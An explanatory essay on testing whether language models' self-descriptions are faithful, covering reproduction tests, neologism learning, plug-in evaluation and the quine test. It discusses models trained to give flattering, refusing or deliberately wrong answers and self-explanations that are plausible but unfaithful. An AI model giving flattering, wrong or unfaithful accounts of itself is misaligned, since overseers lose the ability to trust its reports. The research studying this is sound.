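# When a model's self-description that reproduces a behaviour counts as a faithful explanation

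## What a faithful self-description is, and what reproduction shows

When a user asks a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, how it tends to behave, why it gave a particular answer or what state it is in, the model nearly always gives a fluent reply. Such a reply is a self-description. People who build, audit or use these systems would like to rely on self-descriptions, since reading a paragraph takes far less work than examining a network with billions of parameters. One way to check a self-description is a reproduction test, in which a tester puts it into the prompt (the text a model reads before answering) of another model, or of a fresh copy of the same one, and measures how far the behaviour in question appears. The model that reads the description is the receiver.

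Suppose a customer-service model gives short answers. When its operator asks why, the model replies that users seem hurried. A tester opens a copy of the model with no record of the earlier conversations, tells it that the user is hurried, and asks it several long questions. The copy also gives short answers, and the tester concludes that the model's explanation was correct.

Hurry can make this invented model brief, but it did not cause the brief answers that the operator asked about. No user in those earlier conversations had shown any sign of hurry. The users had asked short questions, and the model answers short questions briefly even when the user mentions having the whole afternoon free.

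### Sufficient and necessary

A factor is sufficient for a behaviour if supplying it is enough to produce the behaviour. It is necessary if changing or removing it changes the behaviour. The table compares the customer-service model's behaviour with that of a variant that gives short answers only when both conditions hold.

| Question | User hurried? | Customer-service model | Variant that needs both |
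| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| short | yes | short answer | short answer |
| short | no | short answer | long answer |
| long | yes | short answer | long answer |
| long | no | long answer | long answer |

In the customer-service model, a hurried user and a short question are independent causes of short answers. Telling the model that the user is in a hurry turns a long answer to a long question into a short one, so hurry is sufficient. It is not necessary, because the answer to a short question stays short when the hurry is removed. The operator's conversations were all short questions from unhurried users, so the answers would have been just as short if the model had never responded to hurry.

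The variant can show the reverse. Suppose its users did ask short questions in a hurry and got short answers. If the answers grow long when the hurry is removed, hurry is necessary for the short answers. But a fresh copy of the variant that is told about the hurry and given long questions still answers at length, because hurry is not enough without a short question. The description fails the reproduction test because it names a real cause, hurry, but omits the short question that is also needed.

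Both ideas come in degrees. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work with counterfactual definitions that Pearl had given earlier. Write x and y for the presence of the factor and of the behaviour, x′ and y′ for their absence, and "if" for a condition that an experimenter imposes:

- Probability of necessity = P(y′ if x′ | x, y). Among cases where factor and behaviour both occurred, this is the share in which the behaviour would have been absent without the factor.
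- Probability of sufficiency = P(y if x | x′, y′). Among cases where neither occurred, this is the share in which adding the factor would have produced the behaviour.
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency = P(y if x, and y′ if x′), the chance that the behaviour would come and go with the factor.

Suppose four in five questions to the customer-service model are short, one user in ten is hurried, and hurry is independent of question length. The probability of sufficiency for hurry is then 1, since every unhurried user who got a long answer would have got a short one if hurried. The probability of necessity is only 0.2, because four of every five hurried users who got a short answer had asked a short question and would have got a short answer anyway. For the variant, the probability of sufficiency is 0.8 and the probability of necessity is 1. If only one question in twenty were short, the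 variant's probability of sufficiency would drop to 0.05 with no change to the model. A reproduction score therefore depends on the tester's choice of questions as well as on the description.

Tian and Pearl point out that none of these quantities determines the others, and that nobody can recover them from observed frequencies alone. Someone testing a language model is better placed than the epidemiologists and courts they had in mind, because the tester can run the same conversation with and without the factor. The only noise in this comparison comes from randomness in the model's choice of words.

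The word "necessary" can mislead here, though. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts an inserted piece of text as a necessary factor in a decision only if the insertion changes that decision. Hurry meets this condition in the fresh copy, because inserting it turns a long answer to a long question into a short one. The tester has correctly identified what caused the short answers produced in this test, but the operator wanted to know what caused a different set of answers.

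### Faithful and plausible

A self-description is faithful if it is true of what the model does and of what makes the model do it. Research on natural language processing (NLP) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to humans. An explanation can have one property without the other. The story about hurried users is plausible, since people do cut their answers short for someone in a rush, but the true explanation is "The question had nine words in it", which sounds less convincing.

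Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would do better at their task, though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system decided.

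The problem is more serious with current models. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe self-explanations, which are self-descriptions that give the reasons for a particular decision, as "highly plausible, questionably faithful". They argue this partly because developers optimise models to give coherent and helpful responses, and because people often find the explanations persuasive even when the prediction is wrong.

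Faithfulness is easier to disprove than to prove. A single short answer to a short question from a user who isn't in a hurry disproves the claim that hurry explains every short answer, but no finite number of consistent cases can prove it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies the process it explains and will therefore be wrong somewhere. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and kinds of input than keep showing that methods are imperfect.

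### What a successful reproduction might seem to support

When the fresh copy gives short answers, a tester could take this as support for any of four claims:

- the text can cause the behaviour;
- the text is correct about what the model does (behavioural accuracy);
- the text is correct about why the model does it (causal accuracy);
- the report rests on information about the model that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack (self-access).

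Reproduction directly tests only the claim that the text can cause the behaviour. The tester compares the receiver's output with and without the text in its prompt. This procedure does not involve the original conversations.

Behavioural accuracy requires a comparison with the original model. "I give short answers" is true of the customer-service model on short questions and false on long ones from users with time to spare. The tester used long questions, so the copy's short answers differed from the original model's normal behaviour but still passed the test. Prediction gives better evidence because a predictor has to get the original model's answer right, which a receiver in a reproduction test does not. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that other models predict a model's behaviour more accurately after reading its self-explanations, and that for the best-performing models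 the explanations fix roughly a third of the wrong predictions. However, a predictor may still do well with a false account of the cause if the false cause and the true one usually occur together.

A tester can infer the cause of a reproduced behaviour only by assuming that the same behaviour comes from the same process. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the work on faithfulness relies on this premise, which they named the model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They leave open whether it is true. The customer-service model is a counterexample, because the original and the copy both give short answers but for different reasons.

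*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a parallel case. It recasts faithfulness as the accurate attribution of causality, and then considers classifiers in which a selector picks words out of a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. In its invented film review, the reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. A selector could classify the review based on the word "Iran" but pass on only the word "disappointed", from which the predictor reaches the same classification. "Disappointed" is then sufficient for the classification and looks like a sensible reason for it, even though the selector's classification was based on "Iran".

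Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, raise a related objection to tests that edit a model's input and compare its outputs. They argue that such tests measure self-consistency, because a model's answers and explanations can agree while coming from different internal processes, which may not even share parameters. They regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Passing a reproduction test is not even necessary. A fresh copy that follows the true description, that it answers briefly when the question is short, will answer the same long questions at length, so the true description fails the test that the false one passed. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, placed models' descriptions of themselves in the prompts of other models. They state that their test concerns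 whether another model can act on the description, and that a failure does not by itself show that the description is inaccurate.

Reproducing a behaviour shows even less about self-access. If the model had given question length as its reason, it would have been right, but anyone with the conversation logs could have found the same thing by plotting answer length against question length. For a report to count as introspection, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require the process behind it to be more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. Shown the thermometer on waking, the person can say correctly whether they have a fever, but has not introspected. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives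 hunger as a contrasting case, because a person knows they are hungry without consulting outside evidence, while others have to rely on the person's face, words or physiological measurements. A reproduction test cannot tell these two kinds of report apart, because the receiver gets the same text either way.

Passing the reproduction test also doesn't single out one text. "Answer in one line" would have shortened the copy's answers, and "the user pays by the word" might have. Some texts that work make little sense to a reader. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words into a model's vocabulary, asked the model what they meant, and checked its replies by plug-in evaluation, which means putting the reply in place of the new word. For a word that produced one-sentence answers, the model offered the synonym "lack",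 and asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to find garbled strings that elicit much the same output as a readable instruction. Because so many texts can produce the same behaviour, the behaviour alone can't show which text correctly describes it.

### What the description is about

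The sentence "I keep answers short because users seem hurried" can be a claim about a general behaviour, one decision or an internal state, and different evidence counts against each claim.

As a claim about a general behaviour, a self-description concerns a tendency across many conversations, so a few exceptions don't refute it. Babu and colleagues work at this level. They give each model 110 choices between two options, repeat each choice several times, and compare how often the original model and the receiver pick each option. It would count against the hurry description if hurried and unhurried users who asked questions of the same length got short answers equally often.

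When a model says it kept an answer short because the user was in a hurry, that self-explanation is about one answer to one user, so averages over other people's conversations can't settle whether it is true. The tester has to rerun the original conversation with the same question and a user who is clearly not in a hurry. If the new answer is just as short, the user's hurry didn't make the first one short.

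The phrase "seem hurried" could also refer to something inside the model. Perhaps short questions lead the model to represent the user as hurried, and this representation then shortens the answer. The description would then be true even if no user was in a hurry. The invented case excludes this by design. With a real model, behaviour alone would not settle the question, so a tester would have to measure or alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Reports about states also need separate treatment because a change of framing can shift them while the model's functional state stays fixed. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes this effect and distinguishes reports such as "I'm uncertain" from explanations of reasoning steps.

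A tester who has not settled which reading of the description is meant can defend it against almost any result. If rerunning the single conversation doesn't support the description, the tester can say it was about a tendency, and if the measured rates don't support it either, that it was about an internal state. Jacovi and Goldberg's first guideline for evaluators is "Be explicit in what you evaluate." Testers should also write down, before the test, what result would count against the description. Babu and colleagues did this for several of their experiments, in files timestamped before the first call to a model.

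Writing down a prediction helps only if the rival account predicts something else. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that an experiment on whether models can detect that researchers have altered their activations did not meet this condition. Every trial was either normal or altered, so "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials, and a high score could not show which one the model was detecting. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, and the four models they tested often mistook these for alterations. In the customer-service case, a hurried user with a short question should get a short answer whether the habit depends on hurry or on question length, so such conversations can't distinguish the two explanations. A short question from an unhurried user can,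 because the answer should be long if the habit depends on hurry and short if it depends on question length.

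## Feeding the description back to the model

The customer-service example was hard to judge because the tester had no control over what caused the original short answers. Hewitt and colleagues solve this by creating the cause themselves. They train an invented word, or neologism, until it produces a chosen behaviour, a method they call neologism learning. They then run the plug-in evaluation, replacing the word with the model's description of it. The description scores higher the more of the behaviour it reproduces.

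### Training one word

Hewitt and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google with about four billion parameters. A language model has an embedding for every item in its vocabulary, a list of numbers that represents the item in a prompt. They added one item to Gemma's vocabulary and gave it a copy of the embedding for either "accurate" or "single", ordinary words unrelated to the behaviour. They then trained only this new embedding.

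They did this separately for seven behaviours: long answers, short answers, one-sentence answers, heavy use of the word "like", flattery, refusals and wrong answers. The questions came from LIMA, a published collection of varied user requests. For the wrong-answer word, a stronger model received each question with an added request for "a factually wrong, fatally flawed, or otherwise incorrect answer". The researchers kept the answers but replaced the added request with "Give me a ~wrong answer", where ~wrong is their label for the new word. Seven hundred questions with three answers each made 2,100 examples. Each example also included a rejected answer, the kind Gemma gives by default.

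The training loss uses both answers. Let r(y) be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer y. The loss, as Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, set it out when they reused the method, amounts to

loss = −log σ(β[r(chosen) − r(rejected)]) − log σ(β r(chosen))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed strength. The first term shrinks as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one, and the second shrinks as the chosen answer becomes more likely outright. Since the rejected answer is a default reply to the same question, the loss pushes the embedding towards whatever separates the behaviour from the default.

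Gemma hardly shows these behaviours unless the prompt contains the trained word. When a judge model rated how wrong its answers were, from 1 to 10, they averaged 1.3 without the word and 7.8 with it. The rest of the model was frozen, so only the word can account for the difference. The plug-in evaluation leaves the word out, so the receiver is ordinary Gemma, and any wrong answers beyond the usual few must come from the description. Fine-tuning changes the model's own weights, so a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly does so whatever description it reads, and the tester would have to find a different receiver.

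Hewitt and colleagues also know which request produced the training answers, so they can compare a description with the request it should match. Nobody can do this for a habit that a model picked up in ordinary training.

### Asking what the word means

The simplest method is to ask the model for synonyms. A synonym can replace the trained word in the training sentence with no other change to the prompt, so the two words can be compared closely, but a single word can't describe much. To get longer descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues wrote a questionnaire of twelve questions, made up of four requests each worded in three ways. The requests are for synonyms, a description of such responses, the tone the model will use, and an instruction that would cause the behaviour. Two of the three wordings add that the user is trying to understand the model.

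Every question ends with the training sentence, "Give me a ~wrong answer." The researchers kept it so that ~wrong would take effect as it had in training. This was sensible because words trained in that one sentence had a weaker effect in other phrasings. But the prompt then asks for both a description of wrong answers and a wrong answer, and a model that complies with the second request may give a false description. In one reply, Gemma listed "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro" as synonyms for ~wrong, then added that the answer to the question was "big".

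The researchers also write the first few words of each reply. A description, for instance, starts "Okay, ~wrong responses are characterized by", and Gemma finishes the sentence. The opening keeps the model on the question without suggesting an answer. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) ask a model to write out a prompt that consists of trained embeddings, and they start the reply with a quotation mark for the same reason. Their models still often wrote a generic line about being a helpful assistant or repeated the user's request. But a model will complete a forced opening whether or not the embedding carries anything it can report, so a fluent completion is not evidence of knowledge.

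The wording of the request also affects what a pass can mean. The last of the four requests tells Gemma to be "honest and introspective" and to give a description that "if used as an instruction, would cause the behavior". An honest description and an effective instruction may be different texts, since the true description of the customer-service model failed the reproduction test. A tester who asks for an effective instruction is asking for a text that will pass the test, whether or not it is true.

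### Measuring what comes back

Hewitt and colleagues score the trained words and the descriptions on 100 LIMA questions not used in training. On the training questions, a trained word's embedding might have picked up details of particular answers, which no description of a general behaviour would reproduce.

The three length behaviours are measured by counting words or sentences, and the "like" behaviour by how many words in a hundred are "like". For flattery, refusals and wrong answers, Gemini-2.5-Pro, a much stronger Google model, rates each answer from 1 to 10. A count is exact but ignores content, so a receiver that replied "No" to every question would score very well on shortness. A judge model can take content into account, but its ratings depend on what it treats as wrong or flattering, and they cannot go above 10.

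To compare such different measures, Hewitt and colleagues convert each average into the share of a gap that it closes:

gap closed = (x − b) / (t − b)

The averages for Gemma's ordinary answers, the training answers and the answers under test are b, t and x, respectively. A score of 0% means no change from ordinary Gemma, and 100% means the same average as the training answers. The formula also works for behaviours that lower a count, because the numerator and denominator are then both negative.

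For wrong answers, b is 1.3 and t is 7.6, so the gap is 6.3 points. The trained word reaches 7.8 and closes 103% of the gap (6.5/6.3). The long description reaches 9.3 and closes 127% (8.0/6.3). The first synonym, "small", reaches 2.1 and closes 13% (0.8/6.3).

| Behaviour (measure) | Ordinary Gemma | Training answers | Trained word | Long description | First synonym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
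| long answers (words) | 778.0 | 1,511.7 | 1,045.9 (36%) | 1,060.6 (39%) | 773 (−1%) |
| short answers (words) | 787.1 | 90.1 | 54.0 (105%) | 22.6 (110%) | 537 (36%) |
| one sentence (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 (98%) | 2.1 (98%) | 7.0 (86%) |
| use of "like" (% of words) | 0.3 | 9.0 | 9.3 (103%) | 3.1 (32%) | 0.5 (2%) |
| flattery (rating) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 (103%) | 8.5 (100%) | 2.8 (17%) |
| refusals (rating) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 (95%) | 7.2 (76%) | 3.1 (23%) |
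| wrong answers (rating) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 (103%) | 9.3 (127%) | 2.1 (13%) |

On average the trained word closes 92% of the gap, the long description 83% and the first synonym 25%.

The description of the long-answer word scores only 39%, but it lengthened Gemma's answers about as much as the word itself did. The word lengthened them from 778 words to 1,046, and the description lengthened them to 1,061. The description is supposed to explain the trained word's own average, and if that is the target, the long descriptions close about 91% of the gap.

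The short-answer scores are misleading in the other direction. The scores of 105% for the word and 110% for the description look similar, but answers averaged 54 words with the word and 23 with the description. That 31-word difference barely changes the percentage because the gap is nearly 700 words.

### Scores above 100%

In the average of the seven percentages, 127% counts as better than 100%, and the surplus from wrong answers offsets the shortfall on "like". If scores were capped at 100%, the average for the long descriptions would be 78%.

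A score of 127% means that the receiver's answers were more wrong than the answers that defined the behaviour. The description suggests why. It tells the receiver to reply with "a single, randomly selected word from a predefined, small list" or with a random string of characters, to avoid complete sentences, and to include misspellings. It never mentions false statements. A random word answers almost no question, so a judge of wrongness will probably rate it near the top of the scale, while a fluent answer containing an error may get a 7 or an 8. Hewitt and colleagues present this text as conveying the behaviour of giving incorrect answers. That seems generous, because the training request called for an answer with something false in it, and a receiver that follows the description more or less stops answering.

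*Concept Tokens* (2026) describes a related method, which trains the embedding of a new word on written definitions of a concept. One concept was recasting, a language-teaching technique. Putting all the definitions in the prompt sometimes enforced recasting more strongly than the trained word did, but the model then often failed to follow its other instructions, such as a request to ask a follow-up question.

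Even a score of 100% would show only that two averages agree. Suppose each of 100 training answers is rated 7 or 8 for wrongness, with a mean of 7.6. A receiver whose answers score 10 on 70 questions and 2 on the other 30 has the same mean, so it closes 100% of the gap even though those 30 answers are more or less correct.

Park and colleagues encountered the problem with real answers. Besides training new words on Mistral 7B, another small open model, they fine-tuned a version of it to answer in under 50 words. The fine-tuned model's median answer was 75.5 words long, while the original model's answers averaged 303. But on some questions the fine-tuned model repeated itself until it hit the length limit, which raised its mean to 346. The gap closed was −16.5% by the mean and 86.9% by the median.

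A tester can guard against this by comparing answers question by question and by measuring something besides the target behaviour. Park and colleagues had a second judge rate accuracy and relevance, in case the model had learned to be brief by saying nothing useful. Hewitt and colleagues used a stricter score when they trained words for five narrower concepts, such as references to islands. Judges rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for fluency and for following the user's instruction. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. The word for payments and salaries got a perfect 2.00 for the concept but only 1.54 overall, mainly because the answers followed instructions less well. Random strings of characters would score badly on such a scale, however wrong they were as answers.

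### Who wrote the long descriptions

Gemini-2.5-Flash, not Gemma, wrote the long descriptions in the table. It received two transcripts of Gemma's replies, one to the questionnaire and one to almost the same questions without the trained word, and had to turn them into a single prompt. Hewitt and colleagues found that not every question drew a useful reply for every word, and they intend the score to measure the total useful information across all the replies. That is reasonable to measure, but it is different from whether Gemma can say what the word means.

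In the transcript for wrong answers, Gemini had to choose heavily among Gemma's replies. Gemma made three attempts at an instruction that would cause the behaviour: to reply with a random word from a list that included "banana" and "elephant", to explain how to build a self-aware AI out of household materials, and to play a philosophical chatbot called Zenith, who writes 500 to 700 words at a time. Gemini's version kept only the random words. In two of its three replies about tone, Gemma wrote that it would be friendly and helpful, but Gemini wrote "completely unhelpful and brief". None of Gemma's twelve replies states that the answers will be factually wrong.

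Gemini could also infer the behaviour from how Gemma wrote. Asked to describe ~flattery responses, Gemma called them formal and almost robotic in one reply, and playful and indirect in the other two. But the transcript is full of compliments to the questioner, and Gemini's description, which closed 100% of the gap, begins with an instruction to compliment the user's intelligence or curiosity. Some of Gemma's replies about tone mention admiration for the user, so part of the description may come from what Gemma reported, but anyone who read the transcript would have thought of compliments anyway. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the word for "like".

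The 83% average is therefore poor evidence of self-access, because an observer who infers a behaviour from samples can write a description that scores just as well. If anything, the second transcript makes this easier, since it shows how Gemma writes without the word. That transcript would work as a control only if Gemini also wrote a description from it alone and the tester scored that description. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, includes a similar comparison. It runs the same describe-and-summarise procedure with and without the trained embeddings, and attributes only the difference to them.

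The synonyms come directly from Gemma, without a summariser. They close 25% of the gap, or 39% if the tester picks the best synonym for each behaviour after seeing the scores.

### Instructions scored by execution

Researchers were scoring texts by having a model carry them out before anyone applied the idea to trained words. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) showed a model five input-output pairs from a task, such as "cat" and "cats", and asked for the instruction behind them. They then gave only that instruction to a receiver, scored its outputs on 100 held-out inputs, and called the average score execution accuracy. Across 24 tasks, instructions from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, scored 43.6. Instructions that people wrote from the same examples scored 66.4, and those from the original GPT-3 scored 6.5.

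These models were given the examples and described those, whereas Gemma was given only the embedding. The scoring is the same, however, and Honovich and colleagues had already found that the score depends on the receiver as well as the text. One of InstructGPT's instructions for plurals was to add an "s" to each word, which is wrong for "life", but the receiver wrote "lives" anyway. For antonyms, InstructGPT often wrote "Reverse the input", perhaps in the sense of giving the opposite, but the receiver spelled the words backwards. When the task was to turn active sentences into passive ones, GPT-3's irrelevant line "The friend wrote the following output:" scored higher than InstructGPT's instruction to swap subject and object, because it somehow prompted the receiver to rephrase the input in the passive.

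For the same reason, an accurate description need not close 100% of the gap. Park and colleagues gave Mistral 7B the same instructions that another model had followed to write the training answers. The instruction to give short answers closed 94.8% of the gap, and the instruction to give answers suited to schoolchildren closed 85.7%. The second instruction describes how the data was produced as faithfully as any description could, so the remaining 14% reflects a difference between the two models.

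### Later tests of what a model can say about trained embeddings

Hu and colleagues replaced the average with a measure that takes in the whole distribution of answers. Their data came from a teacher model with a hidden prompt telling it to love a certain animal, cats for instance. The teacher then did nothing but continue sequences of numbers. The researchers trained 128 embeddings together on 10,000 of these continuations, with the model frozen, and asked the same model to write out the embeddings as text. They scored each candidate text s by how improbable it made the teacher's replies:

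L(s) = E[−log p(y | x, s)] = E[H(p(· | x, s*))] + E[KL(p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s))]

In this formula, x is a request, y is the teacher's reply, s* is the hidden prompt and E is an average over the data. H is the randomness in the teacher's own replies, which no choice of s can change. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the receiver's distribution of replies lies from the teacher's, and it is zero when s is the hidden prompt. A text therefore loses points if it makes the receiver overshoot or undershoot the teacher's behaviour. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions and with unlimited data, the hidden prompt scores higher than any other. Many texts can produce the same average behaviour, but only one can make the receiver match every probability.

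Nobody can search all possible prompts, so they built the text up sentence by sentence. In each round the model proposed 64 continuations, and the search kept the four that best fitted a sample of the data. In 18 of 20 runs the final text named the right animal. The final text's average loss was 0.437, compared with 0.523 for an empty prompt and 0.410 for the hidden prompt, so it closed about three quarters of the gap between those two.

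When the recovered text was used as a prompt, the model named the animal as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the hidden prompt and 4% with no prompt. This result is more convincing than the loss because the search had used only number sequences, with no questions about animals. The model also wrote all the sentences itself, though the search used the data to select which ones to keep.

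The method did worse when the researchers biased the teacher by altering its activations rather than by prompting it. In roughly a third of those runs, the search found a text that named the animal but selected another that fitted the numbers better. Some of the recovered texts also contained invented material. For example, a prompt recovered from data that the researchers had selected to encourage excessive agreement with users correctly ruled out saying anything negative about people, but it also mentioned carbohydrates.

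It is unclear how far any of this extends to other concepts. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the neologism work by one of its authors, says nobody has established when models can describe what they learned this way, and that they may do so less readily for tasks less closely tied to particular words. The clearest negative results come from Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. They trained words on three newer models, each with 27 to 32 billion parameters, for a safety method that depends on a word users cannot type. Their training included questions about the word, such as whether a given answer contained it. In a pilot study on two smaller models, words trained only through requests like those of Hewitt and colleagues failed a test of recognition and consistency in 11 of 12 settings.

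With the extra questions, the three larger models could recognise most of the trained behaviours in new examples almost perfectly, but they were worse at defining the words. Africa and Holmes asked each model 90 times for a one-word meaning of a word they had trained on reckless advice about extreme sports. Qwen answered "imbalance" most often, and "risky", "careless" and "negligence" less often. Gemma's two most common answers were "understand" and "lied", and OLMo's were "entity" and "object".

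OLMo's answers probably come from the embedding that training started with. Africa and Holmes started with the embedding of "thing", and when they asked the same questions about an untrained copy of it, OLMo gave one of the same two answers almost every time. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports a similar result for trained embeddings. When asked plain questions about them, the model usually answered with the blank space that had supplied their starting values. Hewitt and colleagues started their short-answer word from "accurate", and the model gave "exact", "precise" and "accurate" as synonyms for it. A tester can check for this with little effort by asking the model every question once before training begins.

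## Baselines and controls for a reproduction score

Ordinary Gemma seldom gives wrong answers, so Hewitt and colleagues could attribute almost any rise in wrong answers to the description. This is harder for a tester who studies a model's ordinary preferences, because chatbots from different companies agree on many questions of taste and value. The model that receives a description therefore resembles the model that wrote it even before reading it.

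Babu and colleagues designed the quine test around this problem (a quine is a computer program that prints its own source code). Ten models from nine labs each described their own values, preferences, personality and way of making decisions. Each description then served as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message, for other models and for a fresh copy of the model that wrote it. These receivers faced the same 110 choices that the original model had faced under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

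### From choices to a score

In one item, the model chooses between a memorable rounded figure for a headline and the exact figure with its decimals. In another, it chooses between a nation that puts its own poorest citizens first and one that sends aid wherever the need is greatest. The model must reply with a single letter. Models often answer the same question differently on different runs, so each receiver gets every item four times, twice with the options in each order. An item's result is the share of answers that chose option A.

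To compare the author's share with the receiver's, Babu and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Write p for the author's distribution over the two options, q for the receiver's, and m for the average of p and q:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

fidelity = 1 − (mean of JSD over the items)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Hu and colleagues used in their loss, here with base-2 logarithms. The JSD is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when author and receiver always pick opposite options.

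If an author always picks A and a receiver picks A half the time, their average m puts 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B. The author's KL term is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415, and the receiver's is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208. The two terms average 0.311, so the receiver scores 1 − 0.311, or about 0.69, on this item.

A receiver that tossed a coin for every answer would score 0.69 against an author that never changed its answer to a given question. Fidelity is not the percentage of answers that match, so a receiver can get a seemingly respectable score without having learned anything about the author.

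### Similarity before reading

In one pair, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the description and GLM-4.5-Air, a model from another lab, read it. Each score below compares a set of choices with DeepSeek's original ones.

| Quantity | Who answers, and with what prompt | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B (baseline) | GLM, ordinary prompt | 0.886 |
| F-cross | GLM, DeepSeek's description | 0.831 |
| F-self | fresh copy of DeepSeek, DeepSeek's description | 0.929 |
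| C (retest) | fresh copy of DeepSeek, ordinary prompt | 0.985 |

GLM scored 0.886 without the description (B) and 0.831 with it (F-cross). The transfer gain, F-cross minus B, is −0.055 (95% interval −0.099 to −0.015), so the description made GLM less like DeepSeek. Without the baseline, 0.831 might look like a decent reproduction.

The copy of DeepSeek scored 0.929 with the same text, but its retest score, with no description, was 0.985. The retest score fell short of 1 only because the copy's answers vary from run to run. The description therefore didn't work even when the right model read it, since it lowered the copy's score by 0.056, about as much as it lowered GLM's (0.055). The copy was ahead of GLM by 0.099 without the text and by 0.098 with it.

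A high reproduction score is weak evidence that a description is faithful if the model given the description already has the behaviour in its weights. That model would also score well with no description, or with a wrong one whose errors it ignored.

Research on introspection has the same problem. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) asked 21 open models which of two sentences was better English and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies might match its own probabilities better than they match another model's simply because every model is most similar to itself. Song et al. therefore included near-twins, models that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training, and adjusted for how similar each pair was. They found no evidence that models predicted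 themselves better than this similarity would explain.

Babu and colleagues included one pair of models, Hermes 3 and Llama 3.3, that share a base model but had different later training. Under the ordinary prompt, the two agreed at 0.915, above the 0.890 average for other pairs. Their gains from reading each other's descriptions were −0.031 and −0.042, worse than average. A tester who looked only at F-cross would have credited the descriptions for the similarity between related models.

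### The gain from a model's description of itself

The table gives average results for the main kinds of text. B varies because different groups of models read different texts, and Babu and colleagues rounded each figure separately.

| Text in the receiver's prompt | B | F-cross | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| self-description, about 500 words | 0.892 | 0.875 | −0.018 |
| the same, reworded by another model | 0.863 | 0.855 | −0.007 |
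| the same, with an order to answer as the entity described | 0.863 | 0.850 | −0.013 |
| unrelated prose, about 500 words | 0.892 | 0.883 | −0.010 |
| list of the author's answers to the test items | 0.863 | 0.960 | +0.097 |

The self-descriptions produced no gain on average. In ten of the 20 author–receiver pairs in the first row, the receiver moved significantly away from the author, and in one it moved significantly towards it. With C averaging 0.979 over the ten models, the gap-closed score was about −20%, meaning the descriptions widened the gap.

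A null result is informative only if it comes with a bound on the effect the experiment could have missed. Babu and colleagues calculated a one-sided 95% upper bound on the average gain. It was below zero for all six versions of the plain self-description and below 0.01 for every self-description in the system prompt. The largest possible gain was about 0.087, so they can exclude an average gain above about a ninth of that. The bound rose to 0.015 when the description was in the user's message.

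These bounds account for the choice of questions but not the choice of models or descriptions, so a test of ten different models might give different results. As a partial check, Babu and colleagues had three of the models write new descriptions, which gave similar scores.

For six of the models, the measurement slightly favoured the baseline over the descriptions. The baseline compared two sets of six answers per item, while the test of a description compared the original six answers with only four from the receiver. Fewer answers make a noisier estimate, which lowers fidelity even if behaviour has not changed. Babu and colleagues measured the baselines again with four answers per item, and the average gains stayed negative.

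They also tried to improve the descriptions by telling the author, in half of the requests, that another system would have to behave exactly as the author would. This is close to asking for an effective instruction, but it changed the gain by only 0.001 at 500 words. Length made no detectable difference either, though the descriptions ran from 84 to 2,471 words.

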